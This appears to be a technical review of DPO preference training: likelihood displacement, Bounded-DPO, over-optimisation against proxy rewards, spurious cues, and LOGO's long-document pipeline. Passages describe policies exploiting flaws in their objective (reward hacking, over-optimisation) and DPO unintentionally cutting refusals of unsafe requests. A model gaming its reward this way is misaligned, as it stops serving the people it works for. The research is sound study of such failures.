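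The argument overstates the imbalance somewhat, because a given change in parameters moves a small probability less than a large one, which offsets the factor $1/\pi$. Some asymmetry remains, though. A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024), the push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. A preferred token with a probability of 90% gets a push of 0.1, and a rejected token with a probability of 1% gets one of 0.99. The rejected response therefore dominates the update when the preferred response is already likely under the model and the rejected one contains text the model would hardly ever write. When the rejected response is on-policy, meaning the model generated it, the imbalance is smaller and can reverse.

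Preference training can widen the reward margin mostly by lowering the rewards of rejected responses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about financial filings and found that at least 96% of the margin came from this lowering. The loss included a likelihood term, which kept the preferred responses roughly at their starting likelihood. *ACPO* (2026) reports that DPO training on a model that reads images and text ended with a reward of about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones.

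A large contribution from the rejected response is not necessarily bad. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the chosen and rejected terms and suggests that the rejected term may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues limit the rejected term by replacing the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture, $\pi_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $r$ as the DPO reward, their loss, Bounded-DPO, can be written as

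$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_w)-r_{\text{mix}}(y_l)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad r_{\text{mix}}(y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, so suppressing the rejected response can add at most $\beta\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ to the margin. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, that limit is 0.07. In the storage-tank example, suppressing the rejected response contributed 0.6 of the 0.8 DPO margin. Under Bounded-DPO, the same update would give a margin of only 0.27, with 0.2 from the preferred response.

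The cap also protects the preferred response, which keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability, or half with $\lambda=0.5$, as long as the loss on a single pair never rises above its starting value. In the variant of the storage-tank example where the two responses' log-probabilities fall to −62 and −50, the DPO loss improves as before, but the Bounded-DPO loss ends up higher than at the start. The proof covers only a dataset with one pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while some preferred responses lose more than half their probability.

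Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. DPOP, an earlier method, penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability below its starting value.

| Training loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
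| DPO with likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPOP | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest in every column, beating the runner-up by between half a point and one point. Each configuration was run only once, so gaps of this size could be partly chance. Ordinary DPO also raised the small model's IFEval score above the 23.0 it had after supervised fine-tuning, so the dominance of the rejected term did not cancel the benefit of training. The algebra applies to any prompt length, but all the prompts were short, so the gains may not carry over to long documents.

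### How both responses can lose probability

By early 2024, researchers had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss.

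The storage-tank example showed that the loss permits such a fall, but not why it happens. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each possible answer, a DPO update would raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, so the preferred answer would always become more likely. Real models compute all their scores from shared internal representations, so an update that widens the gap between two answers also changes the scores of other answers.

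Suppose a regulation allows operators to fill a tank above 70 megapascals only with written approval, and an imaginary model is asked whether they may exceed that pressure. The model chooses among four answers and has one adjustable number, which represents how permissive the rule seems. Each answer has a fixed position on that scale, and when the number changes, the answer's score changes by its position times that change. The preferred answer, "Only with written approval", is at −1, and the rejected answer, "Never", is at −2.

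Raising the number by 1 lowers the preferred answer's score by 1 and the rejected answer's by 2, which widens the margin. It also raises the score of "Yes" by 1. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentiated scores.

| Answer | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only with written approval (preferred) | −1 | 50% | 21.5% |
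| Never (rejected) | −2 | 20% | 3.2% |
| Yes | +1 | 20% | 63.6% |
| The regulation does not say | 0 | 10% | 11.7% |

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 because the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises from 2.5 to 6.8. Yet the model usually gives the most dangerous answer. If the developer had rejected "Yes" instead, an update with the same effect on the loss would have left the preferred answer at 52%, cut "Yes" to 8%, and raised "Never" to 34%.

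Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% and that of "Yes" rose. They call such a shift to a much worse answer catastrophic. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but it shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes", which is benign.

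Ren and Sutherland describe another mechanism, the squeezing effect. Pushing down one answer raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable answer gains most. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and an update of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third answers lose probability even though their scores rose. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable and one other answer is much more probable than the rest.

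In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the log-probability of the model's most likely text rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO (an epoch is one pass through the data), while the preferred responses and their paraphrases became less probable. The researchers weakened the effect by first fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer improbable when DPO began. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

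Both explanations matter for choosing rejected responses. Sampling from the policy avoids responses that are too improbable, but two samples from one model are often alike, which is the condition Razin and colleagues warn about. The safest rejected response is one the model might well write but which differs clearly in meaning from the preferred one.

### When displacement does harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to unsafe requests from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and labelled refusals as preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so a separate scoring model chose which one to prefer. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to encourage refusal. Using on-policy responses did not prevent this.

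Displacement can also be harmless early in training. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained the same model to summarise Reddit posts. After one epoch, DPO had lowered the probability of many preferred summaries, but in 51.8% of comparisons GPT-4 still preferred its output to the starting model's. A loss designed to resist displacement did no better, at 50.8%. The damage accumulated with more training, and after four epochs DPO's win rate was 34.7%, compared with 51.0% for the resistant loss. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three.

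Yuan's results suggest that the size of the fall does not reliably predict the harm. The results are for correct answers to test questions, which were not in the training pairs. The accuracy column gives the change in percentage points.

| Task | Change in log-probability per token of the correct answer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Write a structured request to a search tool | −1.04 | −3.5 |
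| Sort a question into one of five categories | −1.47 | −30.2 |

The correct answers to the second and third tasks lost similar amounts of probability, but accuracy fell by very different amounts. The output changes only when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one, and how easily this happens depends on the alternatives. Yuan suggests that a search request's fixed structure protects it, while a bare category label lacks this protection.

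This may explain why several studies report harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reviews them, points out that few responses to math problems are correct. A question about a pressure limit also has few correct answers, so lost probability can easily go to another number. A summary has many acceptable wordings, so displacement is more likely to be benign.

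An added likelihood term usually keeps the preferred response's probability from falling. It also prevented the drop in refusals, though removing the worst pairs raised the refusal rate further. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports modest gains from the term on GSM8K but no consistent gains on summarisation. Cho and colleagues add that with common settings ($\beta=0.1$ and a likelihood weight of 1), the term pushes the preferred response's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does, so training becomes mostly supervised fine-tuning.

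The evidence from long inputs is indirect. When Chen and colleagues removed the likelihood term from LongPO, the model improved more slowly and did clearly worse on a long-context retrieval test. Displacement could explain this, but the term also teaches the preferred answers directly, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### One false sentence in a correct answer

Every token has the same weight in the gradient. If a rejected response has ten equally long sentences about the tank and only one is false, nine tenths of the tokens that training pushes down belong to true statements.

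The preferred response can offset some of this. If both responses open with the same words, their log-probability appears in both terms of the gradient and cancels. This stops at the first difference, because even identical words after it follow different text. SimPO divides each response's summed log-probability by its length, so a shared opening cancels fully only if the two responses are equally long. Two answers sampled separately from a model will usually share few opening words, so the loss pushes down the probability of true statements in the rejected one with little offset. Methods that focus the loss on the false sentence try to avoid this.

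*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a related problem with end-of-answer tokens. These appear in both the chosen and rejected responses, so training would have to make them more and less likely at once. The report describes leaving them out of the loss for this reason.

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) measured the extreme case, in which the rejected response is entirely correct. They wanted a model to recall facts from its training documents without seeing the documents again. The preferred response was a verified answer, and the rejected response was the model's own answer to the same question, which the method assumes is wrong. But for one set of questions about facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected answers were correct. DPO reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on these questions from 88.5% to 73.8%.

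For Qwen3-8B, 87% of the rejected answers were correct and accuracy dropped more, from 84.4% to 48.5%. For Gemma4-E2B, only 27% were correct and accuracy barely changed, from 68.4% to 67.3%. Three models are a small sample, but this is what one would expect if penalising correct content lowers accuracy.

These prompts contained a question and no document. A single false sentence should cause a milder version of the same harm, whether the input is short or long, but this is an inference from the gradient.

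### Two answers that are nearly the same

Responses can be similar in wording or in meaning, and the two carry different risks. Razin and colleagues measured similarity with the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes at each token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response. Their score is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

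"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" describes training models on groups of 512 preference pairs with different CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss. A pair that differs in only one figure therefore does not necessarily cause it, although the model can learn little from such a pair except that figure.

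The score depends on length as well as similarity. Two identical responses score zero, but if the rejected response's sum points in the same direction as the preferred one's and is twice as large, the score rises to $\lVert H_w\rVert^2$. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs. All the rejected responses printed in the LOGO paper are longer than the preferred ones, so the score is worth computing for that dataset.

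The experiments removed similar pairs using a version of the score that corrects for length, so that the filter would not favour a particular length. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them, and keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical with short prompts, but it would be a serious loss when each pair takes a long document to make. The experiments did not use long inputs, and a shared document of 100,000 tokens might make the hidden states of two answers more or less alike.

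### Answers that are obviously broken

DPO does not ignore a garbled or off-topic rejected response, because the pair begins with the same weight as any other.

SimPO weights pairs differently because it uses the model's current probabilities. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1 for the preferred response and −6 for a garbled one. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the weight on the pair is $\sigma(-9.5)$, or less than 0.0001, so the pair has almost no effect. The same poor pairs may therefore do more or less harm if a developer reuses the dataset with a different loss.

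Under DPO, the squeezing effect is strongest when the rejected response is very improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, also traces training instability to rejected responses that are easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. The loss on these pairs is already small, but the weight shared by the two responses' gradients often does not shrink enough to suppress the rejected response's gradient, which stays large and noisy.

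The margin between chosen and rejected responses can be wide even when training has made the model worse at a task, as Yuan's training pairs show. Yuan made the rejected responses by having a model shorten good answers and remove their figures, dates and section references, or by replacing the name of a search tool with a random wrong one. By the end of training, the margin was almost as wide on new pairs of the same kind (6.98) as on the training pairs (7.12). Yet accuracy on search requests, the task that the tool pairs were meant to cover, fell from 98.8% to 95.2%. The model could already do the task, so it had almost nothing to learn from the pairs, but they could still do harm. The inputs were short here too, so the effect of broken responses on long-document training is an inference.

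### Differences in length and style

In another experiment, Yamamoto and Kawahara measured how a consistent difference in length and style affects the policy. The questions were about 265 stories that Llama-3-8B had seen in training. The verified answers to the multiple-choice questions averaged 61 words, and the model's own answers averaged 135. The rejected answer was longer in 98% of these pairs. A judge model with access to the story found that about two thirds of the rejected answers were correct. Without the story, it accepted almost nine tenths, partly because it applied a looser standard.

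DPO reduced the model's accuracy on the test questions from 56.2% to 54.6% and its average answer length from 28 words to 15. The model was instructed to give reasons before the answer, but its typical answer after DPO was five words long and gave none. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute this to the rejected responses, which were long, often correct and full of reasons. The result depended on the learning rate, however. At double the rate, the final model averaged 223 words per answer, more than a third of its answers broke the required format, and accuracy fell to 47.0%.

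The correction, style-debiased DPO, swaps the labels of pairs in which the rejected answer is correct and gives those pairs a weight of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. With 100 wrong and 200 correct rejected answers, the weight is 0.5. If the difference in style is the same in every pair, the 100 normal pairs then push the model away from the long style as hard as the 200 swapped pairs push it toward that style.

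The best version scored 59.2%, and three runs averaged 58.6%. Discarding the pairs whose rejected answers were correct brought no clear gain over the starting model. Ignoring the extra length of the longer response when computing the reward raised the score somewhat, to 57.3%, but that model wrote two words per answer.

Style-debiased DPO overshot in the other direction. Its answers averaged 200 words at the best point in training and 382 at the end, when 14% of them ran to the length limit. In one, the model gave its answer near the start and then repeated the same sentence 23 times. This happened partly because the verified answers all ended the same way, so swapping the labels also taught the model not to stop. Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the end-of-answer token from the loss, which reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it.

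The two groups balance only in the average gradient at the start of training. Responses then grew from 28 to 200 words, so style did not stay neutral. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from the added length, since on the questions that only this model got right, the recollections it wrote out usually contained the answer. Writing out recollections would help less when the document is in the prompt.

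A difference in style between preferred and rejected responses can also harm performance on unrelated tasks. In Yuan's main group of pairs, the preferred responses had around 200 words and the rejected ones around 90. Performance fell most on the task that calls for a single category label, where the model began to invent labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Yuan notes that three tasks are too few to establish that the preference for long answers was the cause.

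Yamamoto and Kawahara's stories are long, but the prompts did not include them, and training used sequences of at most 1,024 tokens. Applying the result to long inputs is therefore an inference. It is fairly safe with respect to length, because the DPO loss sums over the response tokens and a longer prompt adds no terms to that sum.

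## Over-optimisation: when the margin grows and the answers get worse

If preference training runs too long, the reward margin can keep growing while the answers get worse. The training loss doesn't show when this happens, because it measures only how well the policy separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Researchers therefore score the policy's answers with a measure they trust more than the training objective.

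### Proxy, trusted measure and distance

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the experimental design that later studies followed. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

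They plotted the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

This is the average, over answers the policy itself writes, of how much their log-probability has risen since the start. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the gold score $R$ followed one of two curves, where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data:

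$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{(best-of-}n\text{)},\qquad R=d\,(a-b\log d)\quad\text{(reinforcement learning)}.$$

In best-of-$n$, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Beyond each peak, the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. In one test, training the proxy on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training it on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help. This suggests that reusing a small set of long-document pairs over several epochs may not help much, although the test concerned a separate reward model.

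### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy reward model, but it shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes training models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human ones. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. The runs that moved furthest peaked after about a quarter of an epoch, and the smallest model over-optimised almost immediately.

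The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a parabola in $d$, so the evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for any particular equation. Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranked correctly predicted the win rate well.

One reason answers get worse is that the loss barely constrains answers outside the pairs. Suppose answer A is preferred to answer B in one pair, B is preferred to A in another, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally probable. Each could have a probability of 50%, or both could be close to zero while an unrelated answer C has nearly all the probability. Contradictory labels like these are likely when a judge is unreliable.

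In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) studied the gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters on chat data and used a reward model to estimate how often their answers would beat those of other models. The runs with the largest gap were often not the best, and in the DPO runs an excessive gap was associated with worse answers after about 1,000 steps.

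More recently, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as the trusted measure. With $\beta=0.01$, most methods, including two with added safeguards, scored highest after 30–40% of the data.

The safe distance also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible improvement that grows as

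$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, moving further from the reference model brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

If we ignore constants, going from 10,000 to 100,000 pairs raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 11.5, which permits a 25% larger KL divergence and an improvement about 12% larger. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a related method instead of DPO, and the theory assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. Still, the result suggests that a developer with few long-document pairs should keep the policy closer to its starting point, and that collecting many more pairs of the same kind would help only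 modestly.

### Learning the cue instead of the document

Poor pairs make over-optimisation easier because they let the policy increase the margin without using the document. Suppose that every rejected response in a dataset contains the phrase "not mentioned", as one in LOGO's photon example nearly does, and that no preferred response does. The policy can make this phrase about 3,000 times less probable, whatever the document contains. With $\beta=0.1$, this alone gives a reward margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.371, the same values as in the storage-tank example.

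New pairs produced by the same procedure contain the same cue, so testing the policy on them will not reveal the problem, which becomes visible only when users ask about something the document does not mention and the model invents an answer.

Length is the best-documented cue. The *Scaling Laws* study of DPO and related methods measured how well the length of a policy's own answers predicted their implicit rewards. Length predicted the rewards much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and better for policies that had stayed close to the reference model. A policy with little capacity or little freedom to depart from the reference model apparently relies more on the simplest difference between the responses.

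The nearest direct test of whether preference training teaches a model to use its context involves images. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. Each prompt contained an image, a question and a caption with accurate information about the image. The rejected responses described objects that were not there. After training, Ko and colleagues removed the caption, left the image in place, and computed

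$$\text{gain}=m(\text{image, question, caption})-m(\text{image, question}),$$

where $m$ is the DPO reward margin. If the caption helped the model tell the responses apart, the gain should be positive. Across 2,000 training examples, it was close to zero for DPO, SimPO and a version of DPO with a length correction. Models with a larger gain also hallucinated less.

The reason, according to the appendix, is that DPO rewards a wide margin for a fixed input, so the loss can approach zero even if the context contributes nothing. Ko and colleagues therefore add one term that rewards a wider margin with the caption than without it, and another that keeps the margin positive when the caption is absent. With both terms, the share of the model's image descriptions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 2.5% to 1.6%. Using either term alone gave worse results than ordinary DPO.

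However, "context-blind" is probably too strong a description of the ordinary model. The near-zero gain shows that the margin barely depended on the caption, but the model still had the image, which may have supplied the same information. Captions also clearly helped during training, since DPO left hallucinations in 6.0% of descriptions without them and 2.5% with them.

A developer could run a cleaner version of this test on documents by deleting the extract and recomputing the margin under both the policy and the reference model. If the preferred answer depends on the extract, the margin should shrink. A margin that stays the same would suggest that the policy has learned a cue that doesn't depend on the extract. Ko and colleagues' one text-only experiment compared a prompt with an empty input, so it provides little evidence about long documents.

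### Should training use easy or hard pairs?

A developer might try to prevent these problems by choosing pairs by difficulty. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for removing the hardest ones. They train a model on other pairs and define a pair's difficulty by the training step after which its reward margin stays above 0.4. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across different training subsets and random seeds, which suggests that difficulty is a fairly stable property.

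Checking every pair after every step takes too much computation, so they use the DPO loss on unseen pairs. They split the dataset in half, train a model on each half, and measure its loss on the other. They do this for three different splits and average each pair's losses. Ranking the pairs by average loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with the ranking by training step.

They then trained only on the half of the pairs with the lowest loss. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

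| Model and test | Before DPO | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.2 | 18.2 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |

The large improvement in chat came mostly from leaving out the hard pairs, since presenting the easy ones in random order worked about as well. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude that hard pairs are too difficult for a small model to learn.

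Mistral also lost more than half of the mathematics accuracy it had after ordinary DPO, partly because it often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the GSM8K score back to 28.6. The filtered models tended to write longer answers.

Some of the gain may also come from the filter, which seems to remove some pairs because they contradict the dataset's usual style. In the three easiest pairs in the appendix, the rejected response is written in a childish voice, full of giggles and bouncing, and the preferred one is plain. In two of the three hardest, the preferred response is chatty or long-winded and the rejected one is short and apparently correct. Such pairs are probably mislabelled, but reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This is only weak evidence against mislabelling, because pairs near the 60% mark had correct labels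 and reversing those would do harm.

For long documents, this filter could be counterproductive. If most rejected responses contain an obvious cue, pairs with the cue will have a lower loss than pairs that require careful reading. Keeping the easiest half would then keep the pairs with the cue and discard those that teach the model to read, including any in which "not mentioned" is the correct answer. This is an inference, since the experiments used ordinary chat data.

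Other work favours smaller differences between the two responses. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that, when a model samples many answers, using a moderately below-average answer as the rejected response works better than using the worst one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter model improved even though neither response was especially good.

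These findings conflict less than they seem to, because removing hard pairs is different from removing pairs with a small gap in quality. A small gap doesn't make a pair hard to learn, since if one model is slightly but consistently better than another, thousands of pairs point in the same direction. A pair can also be hard despite a large gap, as when one response gets a sum right, the other gets it wrong, and the model being trained can't do the sum. In Gao, Li and colleagues' data, quality gaps scored by a reward model or GPT-4 overlapped heavily between easy and hard pairs, which supports the distinction.

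Judges are less reliable when answers are similar. Pairs with small gaps are therefore useful only if something other than a noisy judge establishes which answer is better, and if the model can learn to recognise the difference from the text. A developer who uses the difficulty filter should at least inspect the pairs it removes.

### What the brakes cost

The simplest way to limit over-optimisation is to increase $\beta$. In theory, this keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so it improves less and retains more of that model's mistakes on long documents. In the Reddit experiments, policies that stayed close to the reference model also relied more on length, so a large $\beta$ can favour learning length over the harder differences between chosen and rejected responses.

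In practice, $\beta$ also changes the speed of training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed learning rate. As expected, the KL divergence per token was higher with $\beta=0.002$ (0.83) than with $\beta=0.01$ (0.54). With $\beta=0.0005$, however, the policy barely changed. The gradient on a pair starts at $\beta/2$, so a very small $\beta$ leaves almost no gradient to train with. The common value of 0.1 is well above this range, and the optimisers that most developers use partly hide the effect.

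Kruzhilov also warns against comparing losses between runs with different values of $\beta$. In the storage-tank example, a loss of 0.371 corresponded to a change of 8 in the difference between the two log-probabilities. With $\beta=0.01$, the same loss corresponds to a change of 80.

Early stopping does not change the loss, but selects a checkpoint from before the decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Knowing when to stop is difficult because it requires repeated evaluation with a trusted measure, which takes a lot of resources when the inputs are long.

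Some signals take less computation to measure. Shi and colleagues monitor the model's ten most likely next tokens. If the probabilities of these tokens become less even, or their total probability falls, the answers are likely to get worse. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for agents that call software tools. A positive implicit reward on the preferred response identified good checkpoints better than the margin or the accuracy on pairs did. This may not work for summaries, because win rates in the Reddit experiments initially rose while the preferred responses became less probable.

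A likelihood term keeps the preferred response probable, but it does not reliably prevent over-optimisation. Both this term and a length penalty failed to do so in Nguyen and colleagues' summarisation runs with $\beta=0.01$. The team also trained on a set of chat conversations with $\beta=0.05$ and measured how often the model's answers beat the preferred responses in the data.

| Training loss | Win rate according to a reward model | Win rate according to GPT-4 |
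|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| DPO with length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% |
| DPO with importance weights | 84.6% | 74.0% |

The likelihood term lowered the score by 4.6 points with GPT-4 as the judge, but by almost nothing with the reward model. Their scores differ even more for the length penalty, which is above ordinary DPO with the reward model and 13 points below it with GPT-4. An over-optimisation curve is only as reliable as the measure on its vertical axis, and the judges available for long documents are weaker than those for chat.

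The term may be more useful when the task is to state facts. Shi and colleagues found that models that assigned a higher likelihood to preferred responses recalled facts better, while those that assigned a slightly lower likelihood gave more varied answers and did better on open-ended prompts. Their factual questions did not come with a document, so this is only indirect evidence for using the term on document questions.

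Nguyen and colleagues propose importance weights, which multiply the loss on each pair by the factors by which the two responses' probabilities have changed, up to a cap. In the storage-tank example, the log-probabilities changed by +2 and −6, so the weight would be $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. The pair almost drops out of training once the model has largely stopped writing the rejected response. This works like early stopping for individual pairs and needs no separate evaluation, but the model may stop learning from a pair before it has learned the right lesson.

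A target margin can limit the margin's growth or encourage it, depending on the loss. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), an alternative to DPO, minimises $\bigl(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\bigr)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the reward margin before multiplication by $\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so IPO would reduce the storage-tank pair's margin from 8 towards 5. In the Reddit experiments, IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did and over-optimised less. But in the AlpacaEval 2 comparison that Gao, Li and colleagues report, IPO scored 11.8 on Mistral-7B and 14.4 on Llama-3-8B, both below ordinary DPO.

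In SimPO, by contrast, the target $\gamma$ is a minimum margin. If the two rewards already differ by 2, raising the target from 0.5 to 1.5 roughly doubles the weight on the pair, from 0.18 to 0.38, so training keeps pushing apart responses that the policy already ranks correctly. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) warns that a larger target can worsen over-optimisation when the task is too easy or the model too weak, and that methods without a reference model need extra safeguards.

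The right value also varies between datasets. *$\xi$-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect of SimPO's target depends on how far apart the rewards in the dataset are, while its $\beta$ determines which pairs still influence training. A target tuned on chat pairs may therefore be wrong for long-document pairs, especially if their rejected responses are unusually improbable.

Filtering by difficulty requires six extra training runs before the real training starts, each on half of the data, which adds up to three full passes. With 100,000-token documents, that could take more compute than producing better pairs. Ranking the pairs with a smaller model takes less. When Gao, Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the benefit was only slightly smaller.

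It is unclear how soon over-optimisation begins on long documents, because all the curves above come from short inputs. Tang and colleagues cite reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its objective, as a reason for LOGO's likelihood term, but they do not measure an over-optimisation curve. Some models have lost accuracy on LongBench v2 after plain training on long pairs, but a single score at the end of training can't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better. To find out, a researcher would need to save checkpoints throughout training and test each on questions with verified answers, including some that the document does not answer. Estimating the KL divergence would add little work, since it requires only the log-probabilities of the policy's test answers under both models.

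## Building rejected responses by changing what the model reads

LOGO gets its rejected responses by giving the model worse material to read. It assumes that a model is more likely to answer correctly from a context dense with key information than from one where that information is sparse, as Tang (2025) states in the ICML 2025 slides *(Long-) Context Modeling and Beyond*. LOGO applies this assumption to individual answers without checking them.

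Tang and colleagues had a separate reason for training on whole answers. Judging by which words the models attended to, several long-context models found the relevant information about equally well, but some answered correctly far more often than others. The researchers attribute this gap to the usual training loss, which covers every token of the context as well as the answer. With an 8,000-token context and a 20-token answer, the answer makes up about 0.25% of the tokens in the loss.

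### From a document to a training sample

The pipeline has six steps:

1. Split the document into chunks of 512 tokens.
2. Find the named entities in each chunk with spaCy, a language-processing library, and count how many the chunk shares with the question.
3. Treat chunks that score above a threshold of 6 as relevant and the rest as irrelevant.
4. Have the model write the preferred response from relevant chunks only.
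5. Have it write rejected responses, some from irrelevant chunks only and some from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant ones.
6. Put all the responses after one common context of 16 chunks (8,192 tokens), which contains the relevant chunks and some of the irrelevant ones.

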